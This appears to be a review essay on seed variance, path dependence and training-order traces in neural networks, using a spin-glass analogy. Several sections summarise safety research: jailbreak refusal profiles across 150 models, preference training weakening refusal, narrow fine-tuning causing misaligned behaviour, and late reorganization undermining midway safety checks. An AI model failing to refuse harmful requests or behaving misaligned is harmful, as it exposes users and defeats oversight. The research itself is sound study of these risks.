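Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 5 per cent, and that a larger network raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The average rises from 39 to 56 per cent, but the most common result jumps from 5 to 90. Someone who trains one network of each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing the score jump from 5 to 90 and a 16 per cent chance of seeing it drop from 90 to 5, so an apparent jump with size can reflect the seed. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, in which the most common score jumped at a size where the share of successful runs was changing gradually.

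Size can still impose a real threshold. In the addition task, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three. But the size at which most runs succeeded was larger, so training one network per size would tend to overestimate the threshold.

Strict scoring might have created the two groups, since a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. To check, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly with the network's output. The runs still fell into two groups.

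They also found groups in larger models, though in a less natural experiment. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained model with half a billion weights, then trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up a tenth of the data, one group of runs scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflects formatting and is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge. The training loss across these runs had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the two groups. With the same mixture, all 80 runs of a model three times as large scored about as well as guessing or better.

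A grammar experiment comes closer to the idea of separate states. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure, which English follows, and a rule based only on word order. On new sentences, a network scored 100 per cent if it had learned the structural rule and 0 if it had learned the other. Most six-layer networks scored 100 and some scored 0. Three-layer networks formed a single group around 70 per cent, because they applied neither rule consistently. Larger networks therefore had more distinct outcomes in this task, whereas in the multiple-choice task greater size removed the split.

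A statistical test for more than one peak supported dividing the runs into groups in both the grammar and the multiple-choice experiments. The groups are easier to interpret than spin-glass states, because there are only two and the grammar rules were known in advance. Changing the mix of training sentences changed how many runs learned each rule. Zhao and colleagues compared the runs' behaviour but not their weights, so their results do not show whether a barrier separates the groups.

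It takes many runs to show that training outcomes fall into separate groups. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), pretrained image models learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Each model was trained with five different seeds, which changed only the batches. In two of the set-ups, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar test sets. Those runs may belong to a separate group, but five values drawn from a continuous distribution can easily have a gap between them too.

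### Differences that appear after more training

Two runs can also look equal until further training separates them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a network had to learn the map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the generalization test mixed the two regions.

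The networks' final pretraining losses all lay within a 5 per cent band, and their median accuracy on the familiar version of the new task was 0.89, but accuracy on the mixed version ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The fine-tuning seed had much less effect than the pretraining seed, except in borderline networks. Neither the starting weights nor the data order was responsible alone, since starting weights from a good run did no better than others when combined with a different data order, and a good run's data order did no better than others when combined with different starting weights.

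Yang and Park also tried to transfer the ability from a good network to two poor ones. When they trained the poor networks to copy the good one's predictions on the pretraining text, agreement on the next token rose from 81 per cent to between 83 and 84, but accuracy on the mixed task stayed at 0.07. Training them to copy the good network's internal activity in one layer raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Closer agreement on the pretraining text therefore did not transfer the ability, although the networks still disagreed on 16 to 17 per cent of tokens.

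The Pythia models also differed after fine-tuning. Yang and Park trained them on invented facts about people, cities and countries, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Across the ten seeds, accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million.

Earlier work on BERT had found a smaller effect of the same kind. According to *The MultiBERTs* (2021), fine-tuned models agreed on more than 90 per cent of familiar test examples in most tasks, and using different pretraining seeds lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points. On a set of unfamiliar sentences, agreement was 88 per cent between models with the same pretraining and 82 per cent between models with different pretraining.

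*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem, which it calls underspecification. A training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on familiar data, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one it returns. The paper also found that success on one kind of unfamiliar test is often a poor predictor of success on another. Two runs that perform equally well on the unfamiliar inputs researchers have tested may therefore still differ on others.

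In far larger models, the seed can affect whether fine-tuning has side effects. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this effect in 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights and found it consistently across seeds in only two. We can't tell from this count how many of the other ten varied with the seed and how many never showed the effect.

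### Refusals in 150 models

The most direct evidence about safety-related behaviour comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues asked whether two models trained on the same data fail to refuse the same requests.

The experiment used 25 data recipes, each a selection of pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe. Each of the 75 resulting models went through the same safety training in two separate runs that differed only in the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every final model answered each of 3,212 requests 20 times. A model's refusal profile lists, for every request, the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

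Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation $r$. With only 20 answers per request, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\, \rho_b}} ,$$

where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the correlations each model's profile would have with a second measurement of itself.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
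|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Using a different pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and using different data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. So the requests a model fails to refuse depend much more on its particular pretraining run than on which of these datasets it learned from.

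A correlation of 0.811 is still high, largely because some requests are easy for every model to refuse and others are hard. On a subset of 1,212 requests, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract much of this shared difficulty. The gap between models from one pretraining run and models from different runs on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

#### Reruns from the same seed

Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, using identical starting weights and the same data order. Only the hardware, the software and small arithmetic differences could vary. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844 with each other and with models from the original. Models trained with different seeds on the same data recipe correlated at 0.814, so the seed accounts for only a small part of what two models from one run have in common.

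This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that changing a single weight at the start of training can make an image network settle in a different basin. Nobody measured whether the runs in the refusal study lay in different basins, but accidental differences between runs, too small to control, were enough to change an important behaviour.

In partial reruns, pairs of models were about equally similar whether they shared only their starting weights (a correlation of 0.822), only their data order (also 0.822) or neither (0.823). All these reruns used a single data recipe and very few pretraining runs, so the exact figures could change with other runs.

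Starting weights can nevertheless leave a trace elsewhere in a model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that random starting weights give a transformer slight preferences for certain tokens. These preferences remain detectable throughout training and can be used to identify where a model came from. The two results are compatible, because a trace can survive in the outputs without affecting which requests the model refuses.

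#### How often models fail to refuse

The data recipe has more effect on how often a model fails to refuse than on which requests it fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the variance between models in average failure rate to the data recipe, 32 per cent to the pretraining run within a recipe and 19 per cent to the safety-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 12 to 70 per cent for the data recipe.

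About half the variance remains among models trained on the same data. Differences between runs average out in the image classifiers' scores, but not here. A model's average failure rate typically differs from the average for its data recipe by 3.4 percentage points. If its deviations on the 3,212 requests were independent, they would nearly cancel, and the typical difference would be at most 0.9 points. Some models must therefore refuse more or less often across many requests than others trained on the same data.

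#### Limits of the refusal study

The largest models in the study have 1 billion weights, far fewer than leading language models. The gap between sharing and not sharing a pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, so there is no clear trend to extend to larger models. Repeating whole pretraining runs takes a lot of computing. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, and Chang and colleagues note that each run took about 15,000 processor-hours, or 20 months on one processor.

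All the models also came from one family and had similar safety training. The gap was nearly the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data, but models with much more extensive safety training could behave differently. The program that judged the answers also missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, which a check against human labels reduced to 28 per cent. With human labels for four of the models, the correlation between profiles was still 0.156 higher for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs, though the interval is wide (0.036 to 0.294).

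Related work on larger models is consistent with this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, in two models with 7 billion and 11 billion weights. The study fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, with some variation between fine-tuning seeds. But the two pretrained models differed in design and data as well as in the randomness of training, so the result does not show how much the biases would change if the same model were pretrained again.

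### Separate groups or a continuous spread

The results for longer addition problems and for grammar are good evidence of separate groups, since they come from many runs and the groups still appear under a smooth measure. Other apparent groups are probably parts of a continuous spread. Yang and Park sort their 278 networks into four tiers by accuracy on the mixed task, using boundaries they chose themselves. The tiers contain 216, 47, 12 and 3 networks, from worst to best, without the second peak that a separate group of successful networks should produce.

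The refusal profiles are harder to classify, because the runs clearly do not fall into two or three groups with nearly identical profiles. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and matched every one, by its profile, to the other model from the same run. When they tried to identify only the data recipe of a run they had not used for reference, they were right in 24 of 50 cases.

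The runs could still fall into a large number of groups. If two of a recipe's three pretraining runs had reached the same outcome, models from those two runs should correlate at about 0.98. The recipe's gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that don't should then shrink by about a third. The largest gap in any recipe was 0.209, so a match should leave a gap of no more than about 0.14. The smallest gap was 0.145, which suggests that no recipe had a match. If each recipe had 25 equally likely outcomes, the chance of finding no match in any of the 25 recipes would be about 4 per cent. So if separate outcomes exist, each recipe probably has more than 25 of them, but a continuous spread of outcomes would also produce no matches.

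## When the order of training leaves a lasting trace

Reruns of the same training differ only by chance, but engineers can also change the protocol, for instance by presenting the same data in a different order. A pause during cooling leaves a trace in a spin glass. What a network learns first might likewise leave a trace, even after all the networks go through the same long period of further training.

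AI-safety researchers call this possibility path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. They use the term for several separate properties that they suspect tend to occur together.

| Property | What one would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Do different seeds lead to different behaviour or internal structure? |
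| Sensitivity to the set-up | Do small differences in procedure, such as those between two laboratories, change the result? |
| Distinct clusters | Do outcomes fall into a few types, or spread continuously? |
| Stability of clusters | Does a network return to its type after a small push, and switch for good after a large one? |
| Midway prediction | Can one tell from a half-trained network how the finished one will turn out? |
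| Early intervention | Does a little special training early on change the result? |
| Survival of circuits | Do the mechanisms a network learns first stay in use? |
| Closed-form bias | Can one predict the outcome by comparing finished solutions, for example by their simplicity, or only by following the order of learning? |

Only the two properties about clusters resemble the states of a spin glass, and a network can have some of the other properties without these two. Li and Goldenfeld's linear network, for example, keeps a permanent trace of its starting weights but forms no clusters.

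Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes of path dependence in training. At the maximum, the circuits that form first vary from run to run, later training never deletes them, and the model's general character hardly changes in the late phases. At the minimum, all runs end up alike, new circuits often replace old ones, and important properties can change drastically near the end of training. They take no position on which extreme is closer to the truth.

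### Midway checks and copied procedures

Researchers checking a model's safety may find it easier to examine halfway through training, when it is simpler. If path dependence is strong, what they learn about its goals or honesty probably still holds for the finished model. But if path dependence is weak, the model can reorganize late in training and make the check worthless. For example, a network that will later grok looks halfway through like one that has only memorized its examples.

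Weak path dependence is better for consistency between laboratories, because a second laboratory could copy a safe training procedure approximately and get much the same model. Under strong path dependence, it might have to copy the details exactly, unless departures from the procedure also damaged the model's abilities, which engineers would notice.

This trade-off assumes that if a training procedure gives similar results on every run, its half-trained models reveal little about the final ones. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true. The assumption holds for Opus and Lu's 16 modular-addition networks, which rarely agreed while memorizing and always agreed afterwards. But if every run acquires a property early and keeps it, researchers can predict that property both from a half-trained model and from another run.

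Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether getting similar results from repeated training runs would rule out path dependence. One expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures, because training is so replicable. Another replied that even if all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts led to the same result, a simple intervention could still produce the rare one. Picking out one case in $10^{15}$ takes about 50 bits of information, since $\log_2 10^{15} \approx 49.8$, and a deliberate change to training can easily supply that much.

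The second commenter's example was a network with layers 500 neurons wide, trained on toy data. When training began with about 100 steps under a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then dropped the penalty, the network learned a different boundary between the classes than a network that never had the penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The first commenter accepted that such interventions probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters among runs of the unmodified procedure. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but it also matters in practice, because reruns of one protocol cannot show what a different early stage would do, however many of them agree.

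### Two tasks in opposite orders

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested what an early stage does by training pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order.

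Networks tend to forget an earlier task while learning a new one, so comparing the networks at this point would mostly show which group each had learned last. Mutlu therefore put both networks through the same final training stage, using 5,000 examples of every digit and identical batches and settings. If this stage erased all trace of the earlier order, the two networks would end up the same.

Mutlu compared their internal activity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two layers arrange a set of images in the same way, whatever the order of their neurons. The history score averages over two layers:

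$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_1 + \mathrm{CKA}_2}{2} .$$

| Point of comparison | Pairs | Average accuracy gap (percentage points) | History score | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 common updates | 20 | 0.25 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| After 50,000 common updates | 5 | 0.18 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Rotated digits, after 10,000 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.165 | 2.4% |

In 16 of the 20 main pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, with a gap of no more than 0.2 points between them. When they first did so, their history score averaged 0.139 and 3.1 per cent of their predictions differed. The score rose between 10,000 and 50,000 updates, but with five pairs the rise could be due to chance.

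After 10,000 updates, the two networks disagreed on 2.7 per cent of the test images, which is nearly as often as they could. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, and their average error rates were 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, so they could disagree on at most 2.9 per cent of the images. If Mutlu measured the error rates and the disagreement on the same images, the two networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

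Three controls narrow down the cause. The effect also appeared in the rotated version, where one task used upright digits and the other used the same ten digits turned by 90 degrees, so it does not depend on learning separate sets of labels. Mutlu also froze the networks and trained a new final layer on each. With 500 labelled examples per digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 points between the two training orders, so both networks held the information needed for the task. With 25 examples per digit, the gap was about one point, which could be chance.

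The third control replaced the neurons' usual nonlinear function, which is flat for negative inputs, with one that has a slight slope there. A neuron on the flat part gets no gradient and cannot change. The slope lowered the average history score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, and the score fell in all five pairs. Neurons that have stopped learning may preserve part of the trace, although five pairs are too few to be sure.

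Mutlu did not train pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order and differed only by chance. Such pairs might differ as much as those trained in different orders, since Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training can send a network to a different basin. The experiment therefore shows that differences from early training can outlast a long common stage, but not that the order itself caused them. Showing that would require being able to tell which task a network learned first by examining that network alone. The networks were also small and learned an easy task, and the 50,000 updates were 128 passes through the same images. Once a network fits nearly all of its examples, its gradients are small, so the later passes may have done little to erase earlier differences.

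### A record of repeated displacement

Physicists can store a number in a disordered material, such as a suspension of particles, by repeatedly shearing it back and forth by that amount. At first the particles collide and end each cycle in new places, but after many cycles they reach positions where they no longer collide. To read the number, the experimenter shears copies of the sample by different amounts. The particles return to their places as long as the shear is no larger than the original one, and begin to shift when it is larger.

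Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026) did the same to neural networks in *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*. They trained 50 small networks to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6 and kept the 41 whose training loss had fallen almost to zero. They then added a small amount to every weight, let gradient descent bring the loss back down, and repeated this until the total displacement was 0.001. Finally, they reversed the displacement in the same way.

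After up to 200 such cycles, Kerr Winter and Janssen displaced copies of each network by various amounts and counted the weights that did not return. The count rose sharply once the displacement exceeded 0.001, so the weights kept a measurable record of how far they had been pushed.

A single weight is enough to show how this can work. Say the loss is zero up to a weight of 0.6, measured in thousandths, and rises beyond that. A weight that starts at 0 and gets an upward push of 1 stops at 0.6, because gradient descent keeps returning it to the edge of the flat region. An equal downward push then takes it to −0.4. Repeating the cycle, or running a smaller one, brings the weight back to −0.4 because the upward push no longer carries it past the edge. A cycle of 1.2 does carry it past the edge, and leaves it at −0.6. The record of past cycles is therefore the distance between the weight and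 the edge, and no barrier separates one record from another.

Kerr Winter and Janssen also stored two values, 0.001 and 0.0005. The record of the smaller one disappeared after about 140 cycles, much as the record of a pause in a spin glass is erased by heating it above the temperature of the pause. In suspensions, random noise preserves the smaller record by pushing particles back into regions they had left. Adding random noise to the weights did not preserve it, and strong noise erased the record. Kerr Winter and Janssen had to design noise that pushed the networks back towards the edges of the flat region. With this noise, both records were still readable after 360 cycles.

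Writing a record did not discernibly change the networks' loss on unseen images, so the flat region can hold information about a network's past that no test of its answers would reveal. But writing the record required a deliberate procedure that ordinary training does not include, so the result does not show that ordinary training stores such information there.

Kerr Winter and Janssen list several places where the comparison with materials fails:

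- Overparameterized networks have no established counterpart of the cages in which particles trap their neighbours.
- A particle hits another after moving about one particle spacing in any direction, whereas weights can drift a long way at zero loss without meeting an obstacle.
- A sample has walls. Weights have no outer limit, so random noise spreads them out like an expanding gas.
- The noise of ordinary training does not act like heat.
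- Networks generalize to unseen data, and materials do nothing obviously similar.

### Hidden differences that affect later learning

A trace with no effect on a network's answers can still affect how the network learns next. Take the network with output $uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are its two weights. With weights of 4 and 0.5 it computes $2x$, and so it does with two weights of $\sqrt{2}$. Under gradient flow the product changes at the rate

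$$\frac{d(uv)}{dt} = -g\,(u^2 + v^2) ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. The sum of squares is 16.25 for the first network and 4 for the second. If both start to learn a new target, the first will at the outset change about four times as fast.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analyzed this in simple recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their activity back into the network. They call a quantity "loss-visible" if it affects the output and "loss-invisible" if it affects only learning. Two networks with the same loss-visible quantities gave the same outputs even with noisy inputs, but their outputs diverged as soon as both began training.

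Whether invisible quantities record earlier tasks depends on the network. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again, and every quantity returned exactly to its earlier value. In the network with output $uvx$, this happens because gradient flow conserves $u^2 - v^2$, so both weights must return to their old values when their product does. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights but not on task B. The return was no longer exact when the training labels contained random errors or when the optimizer was Adam.

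Nonlinear networks retained a trace of their earlier training without such help. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical networks, trained one of each pair on task A and the other on task B, and then trained both on task C. After Ger and Barak blurred the values slightly, a classifier could still identify the first task from the invisible quantities, but did no better than chance with the visible ones.

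Language models show a similar effect in a behaviour that matters for safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained model with a billion weights and continued its pretraining separately on six kinds of text, using 500 million tokens of each. All six versions then went through the same instruction training, which also taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about one point of one another on refusal, ability and following instructions.

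The next stage trained all the models to prefer answers that people or other models had rated highly, and it weakened refusal in every one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model that had read ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the model that had read safety text, which included harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. The difference also appeared under reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection.

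Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and only the model trained on the safety text last had the protection. The effect also depended on how much training had come before. In the main experiment, the 500 million tokens were about 1 per cent of the earlier training. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the 500 million were roughly 0.01 per cent of the earlier training, and the protection almost vanished.

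Earlier exposure can also help a model retain what it learns. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on music text and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, general pretraining had already included part of the music text. When the dedicated music training ran until it stopped helping, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text, but the models with early exposure lost less of that ability during the chemistry training.

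Models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with the total fixed. Moving some of the text into pretraining now made the models worse at music at first, but better after they trained on chemistry. A difference in method may explain why Lu and colleagues found that safety text has to come last. They presented it in one block and followed it with web text, while Feng and colleagues mixed the music text into the rest of pretraining.

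### Stages that change the next stage's data

The order of training stages after pretraining can affect even a model's ordinary test scores. *SRFT* (2025) compared supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets rewards for right answers. Reinforcement learning brought substantial gains when it followed supervised training, but models that had already gone through reinforcement learning gained little from supervised training.

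*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests why the order of training can have a lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so an earlier stage changes both the weights and the data for the next stage. Two models with equal accuracy, one trained with supervision and the other trained to copy a stronger model, responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

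In reinforcement learning, a model partly determines its own training data, which correspond to the quenched disorder in a magnet. A magnet has no such feedback, because its spins cannot alter that disorder. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay had expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence relevant to safety.

### Order in the pretraining of language models

Most pretraining uses shuffled text, and there the order seems to matter very little. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, tested whether the point in training at which a model read a passage affected how likely it was to reproduce that passage word for word. The memorized passages were spread evenly over training.

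A more sensitive method does detect a trace of training order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a model assigns to each passage in its training data. Models assign slightly higher probabilities to passages used later in training. The correlation with training order is between 0.001 and 0.1, so order accounts for at most about 1 per cent of the variation, but the effect is clear when measured over enough passages.

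Kuditipudi and colleagues examined more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six, a correlation with training order as strong as the one they found would arise by chance less than once in 100 million times. They could also detect the order of the first pass through the data in an OLMo model that had since been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. Anyone can use this correlation to identify which model another derives from, but the shift in any single prediction is negligible.

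Fine-tuning in separate stages leaves a clearer trace. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a model with a billion weights about six groups of people with invented names, one group after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activity to tell names in the first group from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including names that were not in the classifier's training data. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the fall came in the first few passes.

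With some extra training, the model could also use this information to identify the stage in which it had learned a name. It was right about 80 per cent of the time for names not included in that extra training.

Larger changes of order can affect how well a model learns. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was the same for all of them, with English making up three-quarters of the data. At every size, the models that hadn't started with English were worse at predicting English at the end of training.

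Order may not be the only cause of the gap, because the models that began with English spent 87.5 per cent of their training on it, while the others spent 37.5 per cent. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, but the largest had only about 1.4 bytes of training text per weight in total, so the gap might close with more training.

Their experiments with small image networks are more convincing, because the second stage was four times as long as the first and accuracy had settled by the end. Networks that began by memorizing random labels later learned the real task less well than those that had started with it. By then they had forgotten most of the random labels, so the harm outlasted most of what they had memorized. The harm almost disappeared in wide networks. Harwani and Zheng found that wide networks mostly used different neurons for the second task,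 while narrow networks had to reuse the old ones.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that the order of training data has less effect on larger models. It compared Pythia models trained on shuffled text with others trained on the same text in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All of them went through the same sequence of phases, differing only in how long they spent in each. Differences in training stability were smaller in the larger models.

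### How further training erases a trace

A model's behaviour can change long before the internal structure behind it does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand into several equivalent pairs of simpler symbols. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of these expansions, often half.

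The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions. But when one appeared in a text, they still treated it as equivalent to the others and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on text in two languages showed a similar delay when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on one of them.

The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Training pushes the weights steadily towards the new behaviour, so they move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, and the change takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$. The old structure no longer affects the loss much, so only noise gradually removes it. Random steps of size $\eta$ cover a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so this takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues measured both relations. At a tenth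 of the learning rate, the behaviour takes ten times as long to change and the structure a hundred times as long. A penalty on large weights speeds up the loss of structure, just as it removes the influence of the starting weights in a linear network.

In these models, then, the trace of earlier training eventually fades. But engineers often lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and by this rule any trace still present should then fade very slowly.

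### Traces that change behaviour

| Trace | Effect on the model's answers | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of repeated displacements | None measured | Displacing the weights again |
| Order of shuffled pretraining text | Tiny shifts in probability | Statistics over many passages |
| Stage in which a model learned a name | None known without extra training | A classifier on its internal activity |
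| Kind of text just before instruction training | About one point at first | The next stage of training |
| Early training on one half of a task | Similar accuracy, different mistakes | Comparing answers one by one |
| Early training on random labels, in narrow networks | Lower accuracy | Ordinary tests |
| Reinforcement learning before supervised training | Smaller gains from the supervised stage | Ordinary tests |

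Changing the content of a model's early training, and not only its order, can also have a clear and lasting effect on its behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model that had read extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for a model that had not, although both had the same later training. A model that had read extra text about badly behaved AI also ended below 34 per cent, so one cannot assume that a model will behave like the AI it reads about.

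Traces that appear only under further training are the hardest to account for, because a developer who compares two models before the next stage has no reason to prefer either. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone releasing a model report the data it was trained on last, along with its test scores.

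## What a set of reruns samples and what it can miss

People who compare training with a spin glass often draw a practical conclusion about reruns. Their argument has two premises:

1. Training confines each run to one of many states.
2. Networks in different states behave differently.

They conclude that rerunning the training does not show every behaviour it could produce.

Both premises need qualifying. A large network can stay near its starting point with no barrier around it, and Opus and Lu's 16 modular-addition networks ended up agreeing with one another on every unseen example. But even if both premises always held, the conclusion would not follow, because confinement limits where a run can go as it continues, and a rerun starts over.

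### One long run and many fresh ones

The cold magnet has two equally likely states. An experimenter who cools it once and watches it for a year sees one state. Another experimenter warms and cools it ten times and checks the state after each cooling. This experimenter sees both states unless all ten coolings turn out alike, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. Stronger confinement doesn't change that chance. In Palmer's scheme, each cooling draws a component, and watching longer only explores that component.

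*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast in a network. The network had 1,000 weights and learned random labels for random inputs by gradient descent from several starting points. A sampler with thermal noise then explored the weights around each solution. With 1.8 examples per weight, about the most that gradient descent could fit, the sampler got stuck at low temperature. Weights from the same trajectory had a cosine similarity close to 1, while weights from different trajectories had a similarity of about 0.63. At a temperature a thousand times higher, the distributions of similarity within and between trajectories coincided. With 0.2 examples per weight, they coincided at every temperature tried, so the first premise failed for the overparameterized network, at least under thermal noise.

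The network with two weights shows that reruns can sample the solutions perfectly even when every run is permanently confined. Its output for $(1, -1)$ is the difference between its weights, which training never changes. If each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, this output has a normal distribution across reruns, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Drawing pairs of weights at random in the same way and keeping only those that add up to 2, and so fit the training example, gives exactly the same distribution of outputs, because the sum and the difference of two such weights are independent.

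Averaging scores over repeated evaluations measures one trained network more precisely, but it gives no information about what another training run would have produced. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine trained models on mathematics problems with 20 random seeds each. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, partly because one of the tests has only 30 questions.

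### Behaviours too rare to turn up

Reruns can still miss behaviours, and the simplest reason is rarity. If a share $p$ of runs shows a behaviour, the chance that $n$ independent runs all lack it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1 - p)^n .$$

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 3 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
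| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 2,995 |

The number in the last column is roughly $3/p$. The formula can also be used in reverse to find how common a behaviour could be when no run has shown it. If none of ten runs shows a behaviour, it could still appear in as many as 26 per cent of runs, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If none of three runs shows it, the limit is 63 per cent.

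These figures assume that the researchers recognize the behaviour whenever a run has it. If their tests detect it in only half of those runs, the chance of detecting a behaviour with $p = 0.1$ in any one run falls to 0.05, and they need 59 runs instead of 29.

The share $p$ refers to a behaviour, which many states may have in common. Suppose training has 100 equally likely outcomes. On average, ten runs reach between nine and ten of them, and seeing all 100 takes about 519 runs. But if 30 of the outcomes share some behaviour, the chance that all ten runs miss it is less than 3 per cent. Reruns can therefore leave most states unvisited and still show every common behaviour, so we can't use the large number of states in a spin glass to estimate how many reruns it takes to see a given behaviour.

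### Starting regions and volumes

A set of reruns also has its own weighting. The probability that a run ends with behaviour $f$ is

$$P(f) = \int P(f \mid \theta_0)\, p(\theta_0)\, d\theta_0 ,$$

where $p(\theta_0)$ is the distribution of starting weights and $P(f \mid \theta_0)$ is the chance that a run from $\theta_0$ ends with $f$. What counts is how much of the starting region leads to an outcome. The amount of low-loss weight space that the outcome occupies may be quite different.

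Suppose a toy network has a single weight, initialized uniformly at random between 0 and 10. The loss has a ridge at 9. To the left of the ridge, a long slope leads down to a flat floor 0.1 wide. To the right, a steep drop leads to a flat floor 0.9 wide. The loss is zero on both floors.

| | Narrow floor | Wide floor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the zero-loss volume | 10% | 90% |
| Share of runs that end there | 90% | 10% |
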